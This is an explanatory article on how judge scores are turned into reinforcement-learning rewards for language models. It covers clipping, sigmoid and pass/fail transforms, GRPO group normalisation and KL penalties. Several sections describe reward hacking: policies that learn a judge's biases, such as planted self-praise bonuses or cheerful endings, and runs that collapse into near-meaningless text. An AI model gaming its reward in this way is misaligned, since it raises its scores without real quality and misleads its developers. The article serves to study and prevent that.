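# Pass/fail, clipped and graded rewards versus fine-grained judge scores in language model training

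## From a judge's verdict to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response is scored, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. A program can score a sum by checking the answer, or code by running tests. Essays and medical advice can't be checked this way. For these, developers use either a reward model, which is a network trained on people's or AI systems' preferences between responses, or a general language model prompted to grade (see the survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Both are called *judges*. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

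Developers can change a judge's scores before using them in training. They can cap extreme scores, compress the whole scale into a narrow range, sort the scores into a few grades, or keep only pass or fail. The *training reward* is the number that the training algorithm receives. Its form matters because judges often give different scores to equally good responses, and a policy in training can learn to produce whatever earns the extra points. A coarser reward turns some of those differences into ties, along with some real differences in quality.

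In a single training step, the prompt might be "Why does the Moon always show the same face to the Earth?" The policy samples eight responses, A to H, which differ because sampling is random. The judge returns eight scores, say 4.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 0.2, −0.1, −1.5 and −3.0. The training code converts these into rewards and compares each reward with the average of the eight. It then changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that responses with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable. The next step does the same with other prompts, and a run consists of hundreds or thousands of steps.

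### What a judge returns

A reward model returns a real number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses, then

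P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the labelled pairs, which makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. A gap of 0.4, like the one between B and C above, then stands for a predicted 60% chance that a person would prefer B. The gap of 1.4 between A and B stands for 80%.

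The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction. Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the best policy either. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This does no harm when the raw score is the reward, but a fixed limit or pass mark can correspond to quite different levels of quality on different prompts unless someone has calibrated the scale. These scores also rarely tie. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a continuous reward model puts all responses in a strict order, although many prompts have several equally useful answers. They call scoring equal responses differently *oversensitivity*.

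A prompted language model more often returns a rating, from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100. In practice, judges use only part of these scales. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that responses preferred by people or a stronger model often scored above 8 out of 10, that rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and that ties were common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about twenty different values, and two comparable responses to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. GPT-5 could often tell tied responses apart when asked to compare them directly. On 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the reference labels did not, it picked a winner almost every time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

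A judge's coarsest output is a yes/no verdict. The same judge can also supply a fine-grained score, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) asks the model whether a solution is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Two answers with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.55 would both most likely get a "Yes" verdict, but their scores differ widely. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one verifier both ways in training, as a 0 or 1 and as the probability of the verdict. A judge that gives ratings can similarly be scored by the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average is more accurate, partly because it produces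 fewer ties. The gain shrinks when the judge reasons in writing first, since the probabilities then tend to concentrate on one rating.

How fine-grained a score is therefore depends as much on how one reads it from the judge's output as on the judge itself. Later steps can change it again. For example, adding up a judge's yes-or-no answers on many separate criteria gives a score with many possible values, known as a checklist or rubric reward.

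### From a reward to an update

Training aims to raise the expected reward of a response y drawn from the policy π for a prompt x. If one treats the whole response as a single action, as Su and colleagues do, the gradient of that expectation is

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable, and the reward sets the size of the step. This is the *policy gradient*, and in this plain form it is noisy. If all eight rewards are positive, every sampled response is pushed towards higher probability, and only the relative sizes of the pushes carry information. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the *advantage*, instead.

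GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most of the experiments in this field use, takes its baseline from the group of responses itself:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The eight Moon scores have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 2.16. Response A gets an advantage of +1.49, B +0.84, C +0.66, and so on down to −1.75 for H. If B and C are equally good, B is still reinforced 28% more strongly than C. When all eight rewards are the same, the group is *uniform* and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Su and colleagues then set every advantage to zero, and *OR Else* (2026) sets a minimum for the standard deviation, which also makes every advantage zero, so the group contributes nothing to learning. Dividing by the standard deviation has other effects when the scores are close together. GRPO also clips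 the ratio between a token's new and old probability, but this limits the size of a step and doesn't change the rewards.

Most recipes add a charge for drifting away from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_start) over the policy's own responses, and a coefficient β sets the price. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Rafailov and colleagues both give the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence:

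π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from preferences or from checkable answers.

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in frequency when β is small. Suppose the starting model produces B and C equally often. With β = 1, the gap of 0.4 makes B about 1.5 times as frequent as C in the best policy. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(4), or about 55. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scoring response or responses. If scores never tie, that means a single response, however small its lead. Under a pass/fail reward, every passing response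 gets the same factor, exp(1/β), so passing responses keep the proportions they had in the starting model. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and GRPO's rescaling shifts it, so the formula indicates the direction in which training pushes the model but doesn't predict the final frequencies.

### Reward hacking

A policy can collect more reward by getting better or by exploiting the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing a judge's score as a sum:

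score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is the part of the score that changes when the judge reads the same response twice. It slows training but tends to average out, since no style of writing consistently raises it. Bias depends on the response, for example on its length or confident tone. Viswanathan and colleagues treat bias as random scatter in their proofs, but they note that it is really a fixed function of the response, so a policy can learn it. *Reward hacking* occurs when the training reward rises while true quality stalls or falls, which in terms of the sum means that the average bias goes up and the average quality does not. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, experimenters instead use a *gold score* from a stronger judge, people or a checkable answer, and keep it out of training.

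A judge's scores may differ from the gold scores before training begins, even without reward hacking. Training causes only the later growth in this gap, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting how much the gap has grown since the starting model, provided that the two scores share a scale.

A judge's bias that people tolerate in a benchmark can be a problem in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed several biases in language-model judges, including preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own. Much of their effect disappears when the task is to rank finished systems. A bonus that all systems receive equally cancels out, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding by Brocai and Becker that disagreement in text ranking occurs mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, which limits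 the damage to the ranking.

Training offers neither protection. The eight responses in a group come from one policy and answer one prompt, so near-equal pairs are probably common, and the advantage depends entirely on the comparisons among them. Judges are weaker at exactly these. In Landesberg's data the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the apparent agreement concerned which prompts had good answers, and subtracting the group mean removes that part. (The study tested the choice of one response out of four and did no training, so its bearing on training is an inference.)

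Training also repeats the selection. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for a cheerful closing sentence, which the starting model writes in 5% of its responses, good and bad alike. This bonus would hardly affect a leaderboard. In the KL formula with β = 0.1, however, it multiplies the odds of a cheerful ending by exp(3), about 20, and raises the share of responses with one from 5% to 51% without improving the answers.

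Wang and colleagues produced such drift on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response showed a planted feature, such as self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of dataset and planted bias, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before this training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Hacking did not appear in the other two combinations. A policy can learn to exploit a feature only if it produces that feature and is rewarded for it, and a rare feature may never come up.

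### One group of scores in five forms

The table shows the eight Moon scores after each of the usual transformations. The true-quality values are assumed: A is excellent, B, C and D are equally good, E and F are equally half-right, G is wrong, and H is wrong and off topic. *Clipping* replaces scores above 2 with 2 and scores below −2 with −2. The sigmoid is a *bounded transform*, which compresses scores into a fixed range but keeps their order. The three grades have cutoffs at −1 and 1, and the pass mark is 0. A gap between two scores counts as spurious if the responses are equally good.

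| Response | True quality | Raw score | Clipped at ±2 | Sigmoid | Three grades | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
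| Spurious gaps turned into ties (of 4) | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Real gaps turned into ties (of 24) | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Clipping changes only the scores at the extremes. It removes the excellent answer A's lead over B and C but leaves the meaningless gap between E and F unchanged. The sigmoid removes no gaps but changes their relative sizes. The real difference of 1.4 between A and B shrinks to 0.05, while the spurious difference of 0.3 between E and F shrinks only to 0.07 and is now the larger of the two.

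The three grades do best here, but the example favors them because the scores fall into clusters and both cutoffs lie between clusters. The pass mark falls inside a cluster. It correctly merges B, C and D, but it turns the spurious gap between E and F into the largest gap the reward allows. The half-right answer E had an advantage of −0.27 with raw scores, but pass/fail gives it +0.77, the same as A, so the update makes it more probable. Moving the pass mark to 1 would remove all four spurious gaps, but also eight real ones.

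Anyone who makes a reward coarser therefore has to ask which real differences between responses it removes along with the spurious ones. An experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, shows how losing real differences can hurt training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 0–10 ratings on each criterion matched the gold labels less often than true/false verdicts did in all four settings, yet the policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. They think the most likely reason is that ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of responses contained differences the policy could learn from.

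Ignoring fine distinctions does not make a reward safe in general either. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. They prove that when policies can mix their actions at random, two reward functions can avoid this only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. In the table, for example, a policy that always answers with E passes every time, while one that answers with A half the time and F the other half passes only half the time, even though its average quality is higher (3 against 2). The raw scores would have ranked these two policies correctly. The definition is strict because a reward counts as hackable if such a pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other.

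## How group normalisation enlarges small score differences

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores, so the absolute size of the score differences has no effect. Suppose a judge gives eight responses to one prompt scores of 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and so on up to 8.07, and gives eight responses to another prompt scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. A reader would probably find the first eight equally good, while the second eight range from terrible to very good.

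| | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 8.00 to 8.07 in steps of 0.01 | 1 to 8 in steps of 1 |
| Mean | 8.035 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0229 | 2.29 |
| Best score minus mean | 0.035 | 3.5 |
| Advantages, worst to best | −1.53, −1.09, −0.65, −0.22, 0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53 | −1.53, −1.09, −0.65, −0.22, 0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53 |

Group normalisation gives the same advantages if every score r in a group becomes a·r + b, with a positive. Subtracting the mean removes b. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels a, because the standard deviation and each score's distance from the mean both scale by a. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, only the sign of the score difference remains. The higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other −1, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 7.

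Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which slightly reduces the enlargement. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) includes this constant in the formula as ε, and a typical value is 0.0001. At that value, it lowers the advantages in the narrow group above by 0.4%, and it halves them only when the standard deviation is also 0.0001.

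### A lead of one step

Many judges use a coarse scale, so most responses in a group may tie. Suppose seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores δ higher. The mean lies δ/8 above the tied score, so the leader is 7δ/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is δ√7/8. Dividing one by the other gives the leader an advantage of √7, about 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight under the root. The leader then gets 2.47 and the others −0.35.)

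Because δ cancels, an 8.1 among seven 8.0s gets the same advantage as the only correct solution among seven wrong ones. This is also the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1). If a judge adds a small bonus for a cheerful closing sentence, and only one of eight otherwise tied responses has one, that response gets the maximum advantage whether the bonus is 0.3 points or 0.003.

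Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, met this problem while training models to recommend films. Their data were Reddit requests that several people had answered, and one possible reward for a recommended title was the share of those people who had named it. With 40 people, the possible rewards are 1/40 apart. If only one of the eight sampled lists earns a reward at a given position, for a title that one person named, normalisation gives that title the same advantage as if all 40 people had named it, even though its reward is 1/40 as large.

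Pass/fail rewards do not have this problem. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation is between 0.33 (a single pass or a single fail) and 0.5 (an even split). Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

One run with the averaged reward diverged. The Llama model's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. However, a Qwen model trained normally on the same reward with an added control on list length. The paper describes 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

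A single extreme score has the opposite effect and can hide real differences among the other responses in its group. If response A in the Moon example had scored 40 instead of 4, the standard deviation would have risen from 2.16 to 13.2. The advantage of the good answer B would have dropped from +0.84 to −0.20, and the gap in advantage between B and the off-topic answer H would have shrunk from 2.59 to 0.42.

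### Which changes to the reward still matter

Linear rescaling of a judge's scores therefore has no effect under GRPO. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–100 leaves every advantage the same. The balance between the advantages and the KL penalty also stays the same, because GRPO applies that penalty separately.

Increasing transforms have no effect on a pass/fail reward after group normalisation, because mapping two values to two others is a linear rescaling, which normalisation removes. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) had to work around this in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They wanted training to concentrate on problems that the starting model rarely solves, so their theory multiplied the reward for a pass by a factor that is larger for harder problems. All responses to a problem share its factor, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it exactly. The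 factor has an effect only if it is applied after the division or if the division is removed.

When scores take more than two values, a nonlinear transform changes the advantages because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Matrenok and colleagues applied such a transform before GRPO's group normalisation on coding tasks, where the reward was the fraction of tests passed. The trained models did slightly worse on a single attempt but better when the best of many attempts counted.

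A smooth curve has little effect on the advantages in a narrow group, however, because it is almost a straight line over a short range. Passing scores of 8.00 to 8.07 through a sigmoid compresses them to a range of about 0.00002. Without the small constant in the denominator, dividing by the standard deviation would restore the best response's advantage to 1.51, compared with 1.53 without the sigmoid. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage falls to about 0.10, so a constant meant to prevent a numerical error can determine whether the group has much effect on training.

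The difference between two responses' advantages is the difference between their scores divided by the group's standard deviation. If a transform leaves the scores even slightly unequal, the division can still enlarge the difference, so only a tie removes it. Merging scores into grades creates ties, but it also widens the gap between two nearly equal scores when a cutoff falls between them, as happened with E and F in the Moon example.

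### Noise

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do harm when score differences reflect noise rather than quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a reward as true quality plus noise and considers the case where the noise is large compared with the differences in quality. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance of the scores. In a group of equally good responses, it makes up all of it. After the division, both groups have advantages of the same overall size, so the second group changes the policy as strongly as the first even though its score differences are all noise. Without the division, the second group's advantages would be about a tenth as large as the first's.

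They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using eight responses per prompt and fine-grained scores from a reward model. They ran the same comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base with competition mathematics problems, where a program marked each answer 1 or 0.

| Reward and measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 48.74% | 52.57% |
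| Reward model: Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Reward model: distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Exact pass/fail: correct on one attempt, average of four benchmarks | 23.40% | 23.50% |
| Exact pass/fail: solved within 128 attempts, average of four benchmarks | 53.42% | 53.37% |

Removing the division helped with the noisy, fine-grained reward and made almost no difference with the exact one. The gain on AlpacaEval also appeared in two other pairs of runs, which added a bonus for varied answers (48.48% to 53.82%, and 51.64% to 55.15%). In the second pair, though, the Arena-Hard result fell from 69.7% to 68.8%.

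Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the mathematics rewards being free of noise. The limit of 1.51 on the effect of the division is a simpler explanation, since it would also apply to noisy pass/fail verdicts. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no run used noisy pass/fail rewards. It also compares single training runs, and GPT-4o judged the two win rates, so some of the gain could reflect GPT-4o's preferences. The result still supports the view that the division is riskier with fine-grained scores from a learned judge.

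Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, reach a similar result mathematically. They show that the mean squared error of a prompt's estimated gradient under GRPO is at least

(1/K) · (noise variance / reward variance) · (average squared length of ∇ log π),

where K is the number of responses and the reward variance is the variance of the scores within the prompt's group. With the noise in the example above, this minimum error is about a hundred times larger for the group of equally good responses than for the group with real differences.

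Group normalisation probably enlarges small score differences more as the policy improves. In experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, the reward variance within groups collapsed late in training. Four separate training runs each used only one quarter of the groups, ranked by variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The model evidently learned less from groups with similar scores, though this doesn't prove that dividing by the standard deviation was the cause, since such groups carry little information under any algorithm.

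The lower bound covers only random noise, but the division enlarges a judge's consistent biases in the same way. Once a policy is good enough that its responses to the same prompt are usually about equally good, a judge's slight preference for longer answers can account for most of the remaining spread in scores. The division then gives that preference the weight that real differences in quality had earlier in training.

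### Alternatives and their costs

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The best response then gets an advantage of 0.035 in the narrow group and 3.5 in the wide group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean is the same, apart from a constant factor, as comparing each response with the average of the others.

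Leaving out the division can help even when the rewards contain no judge error. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and rewarded it with the Brier score or the log score, two scoring rules under which an honest probability earns the best expected score. As training went on, both scores became steadily worse with the division than without it. The model's top choice was right about as often in both cases, but the model trained with the division had become overconfident.

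Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's forecasts lie close to 90%. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error, raising the forecast by one percentage point gains about 0.002 if the event happens and loses about 0.018 if it doesn't. Over ten such events, nine small gains balance one large loss, so the forecast stays at 90%. The division in group normalisation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so nine upward updates outweigh one downward update and the forecast drifts towards 100%.

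Leaving out the division has a drawback too, because training then gives less relative weight to problems that the model rarely solves. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives an evenly split group about 1.5 times the weight of a group with a single pass. Without the division, the ratio rises to 2.3. In a simulation with 6,000 simple artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while the variant without the division stalled.

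In Wang and colleagues' agent experiments, GRPO and Dr. GRPO performed about equally well on three of four tasks. In the fourth, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. GRPO reached a peak success rate of 70.9% on this task, compared with 23.2% for Dr. GRPO. A likely reason is that Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, the reward's contribution to updates shrinks when a group's rewards barely differ, while the KL penalty and other regularising terms stay the same size and come to dominate. However, Dr. GRPO also corrects for response length differently, so the division may not explain the whole difference.

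On ordinary school mathematics, the choice seems to matter little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that left out both the division and the length correction. This gain is no larger than the variation between runs that differ only in random seed.

Problems can also arise when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Models trained with standard GRPO used the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, models averaged 0% over five runs, although their correctness reward rose higher during training than with standard GRPO. Normalising each reward separately before combining them raised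 correct formatting to 80.66% and average accuracy to 32.81%, compared with 30.18% accuracy for standard GRPO.

A compromise is to divide by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch of prompts. If a batch contained only the narrow and wide groups, the standard deviation of all 16 scores around their group means would be 1.62. The best response would get an advantage of 0.02 in the narrow group and 2.16 in the wide group. Multiplying every score by ten would still leave the advantages unchanged, but the wide group's best response would keep an advantage a hundred times larger than the narrow group's.

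Li and colleagues compared group scaling with batch scaling in their film, book and music recommenders, using 0/1 rewards based on checking each title against one person's suggestions. Group scaling gave better recall in six of ten settings and batch scaling in four, but most differences were small. With the averaged reward, training stayed stable under batch scaling in the setting where it had diverged under group scaling, although group scaling did better on a smaller model once they controlled the length of the lists.

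Batch scaling and unscaled advantages both rely on a score gap of a given size meaning about the same on every prompt. This is a reasonable assumption for a Bradley–Terry reward model, where a gap corresponds to a predicted probability of preference. It is less safe for a prompted judge, which may score one kind of task from 8 to 9 and another from 2 to 9. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would correct for such differences in scale, but it would also remove real differences in how much the responses vary in quality.

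Another option is to keep the division but skip the groups with the least variation. When Wang and colleagues did this with GRPO, the average peak success rate on their four tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.2%. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where the rate rose by 9 points. It fell by 3 points on FrozenLake, where the variance differed little between groups and the filter therefore discarded useful data almost at random.

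### PPO with a learned critic

PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward instead of comparing responses within a group. A response's advantage is roughly its reward minus this prediction. If the critic predicted the two group means correctly, the best responses in the narrow and wide groups would get advantages of 0.035 and 3.5. Many implementations then standardise the advantages over the whole batch, which preserves the ratio of 100 to 1.

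The size of the reward matters under PPO. Developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so multiplying the judge's scores by ten shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by ten. Under PPO, a sigmoid that shrinks the differences among high scores also weakens the updates that depend on those differences. GRPO restores most of the updates' strength by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A reward transform that works under PPO may therefore do very little under GRPO.

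## Clipping, ceilings and S-shaped transforms

Reward clipping comes from work on video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a network called DQN to play seven Atari games with the same settings for each. The reward was the change in the game's score, which varies greatly in size from game to game. So during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, but tested the agents on the real scores.

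Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to keep DQN's prediction errors on a similar scale, which let one learning rate work for every game. DQN learns to predict future rewards, so large rewards cause large prediction errors, which cause large changes to the network. Mnih and colleagues noted that clipping could also affect performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

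*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed how clipping rewards changed agents' behavior. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns far fewer, but after clipping each is worth 1. An agent trained this way maximizes how often it scores instead of how much, and it pursued ghosts no more than pellets. The paper replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that keeps the real rewards and rescales the network's prediction targets. The new agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. It matched or beat the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games, but the median gain was only 0.4%.

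Clipping also helped in some games. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on unclipped rewards learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and ends the level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clipping as a change of objective that can make learning easier but leads to poor policies when the new objective doesn't match the real one. Later Atari agents, such as Agent57, mostly avoid this problem. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they compress the network's predictions of future reward instead of clipping the rewards.

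In Atari, the game score was the true objective, so every difference that clipping removed was a real difference in performance. A judge's scores contain errors, so clipping them may remove some errors along with real differences. Clipping also keeps the rewards small, as it did in Atari. Experiments on language models often don't separate these two benefits.

### The transforms

The simplest transform is a fixed ceiling c, which turns a judge's score r into min(r, c). Adding a floor of −c gives clip(r, −c, c). In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested fixed limits on models that had learned to write longer and longer answers. A well-chosen limit improved results with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no critic. A limit of 1 hindered learning because it also removed the reward for better answers. They found no simple rule for choosing c.

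Running clipping sets the limits from the scores seen so far:

clip(r, μ − s, μ + s),

where μ is the running mean and s the running standard deviation. These limits move. If the policy's scores rise, for good or bad reasons, μ rises too and takes the ceiling with it.

Min–max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far:

(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

The result lies between 0 and 1. At any one moment the rescaling is linear, so the gaps between scores keep their relative sizes.

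The log-sigmoid transform has a derivation behind it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They want training to multiply each response's starting probability by P(good)^(1/β). The KL formula multiplies it by exp(reward/β), so the two agree if the reward is the logarithm of P(good). In the Bradley–Terry model, P(good) is the sigmoid of the score difference, which gives

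log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, raw scores multiply the starting model's odds of producing the better response rather than the other by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between these responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can measure it reliably.

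The reference determines where the curve flattens. For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 responses sampled per prompt from the starting model. For harmlessness, it came from variations of "I can't answer that." If the judgments are independent, the sum of several transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on every property, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. A response with a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties then scores higher than one with chances of 45% and 99%, although their raw scores add up to the same total.

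Preference as Reward, or PAR, uses the sigmoid without the logarithm:

(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

where the M reference scores belong to responses that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. The reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to one of the old ones. It starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and can't exceed 1.

The table shows how much extra reward a response earns when its score rises by two points, with the reference at 0.

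| Rise in score | Raw score | Ceiling at 2 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the ceiling creates exact ties. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, so it still strongly rewards improvements to very bad responses. The sigmoid has limits on both sides and gives little reward for such improvements.

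A steeper sigmoid behaves more like a pass mark. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) centers a sigmoid on a threshold for each prompt and adds a setting for its steepness. At zero steepness the reward has no effect, and as steepness grows the reward approaches a hard cutoff. A steeper sigmoid can enlarge spurious gaps as well as shrink them. In the Moon example, multiplying the scores by 10 before applying the sigmoid shrinks the gap between the equally good B and C to less than a billionth, but widens the gap between the equally good E and F, whose scores lie on either side of 0, from 0.07 to 0.61.

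### The PAR experiments

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared these transforms under PPO in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on preferred answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, and trained a reward model that picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Each PPO run made one pass over about 33,000 examples, and PAR used ten reference responses per prompt.

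DeepSeek-V3 compared the resulting models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded them from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the effect of answer length on the judge.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
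| Running clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had broken down. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model trained on unshaped scores answered with a nearly meaningless string of technical and poetic words. The table therefore mostly shows which rewards prevented a breakdown. When Fu and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last one, they found only a limited gain in peak performance. PAR's main practical advantage is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right time.

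The setup may also have been unusually prone to breakdown. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN's reward model, which tries to separate quality from length, and it too ended with a win rate of 0.0%, although Chen and colleagues had found that the model improved the trained policy in their experiments. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7% without transforming the scores.

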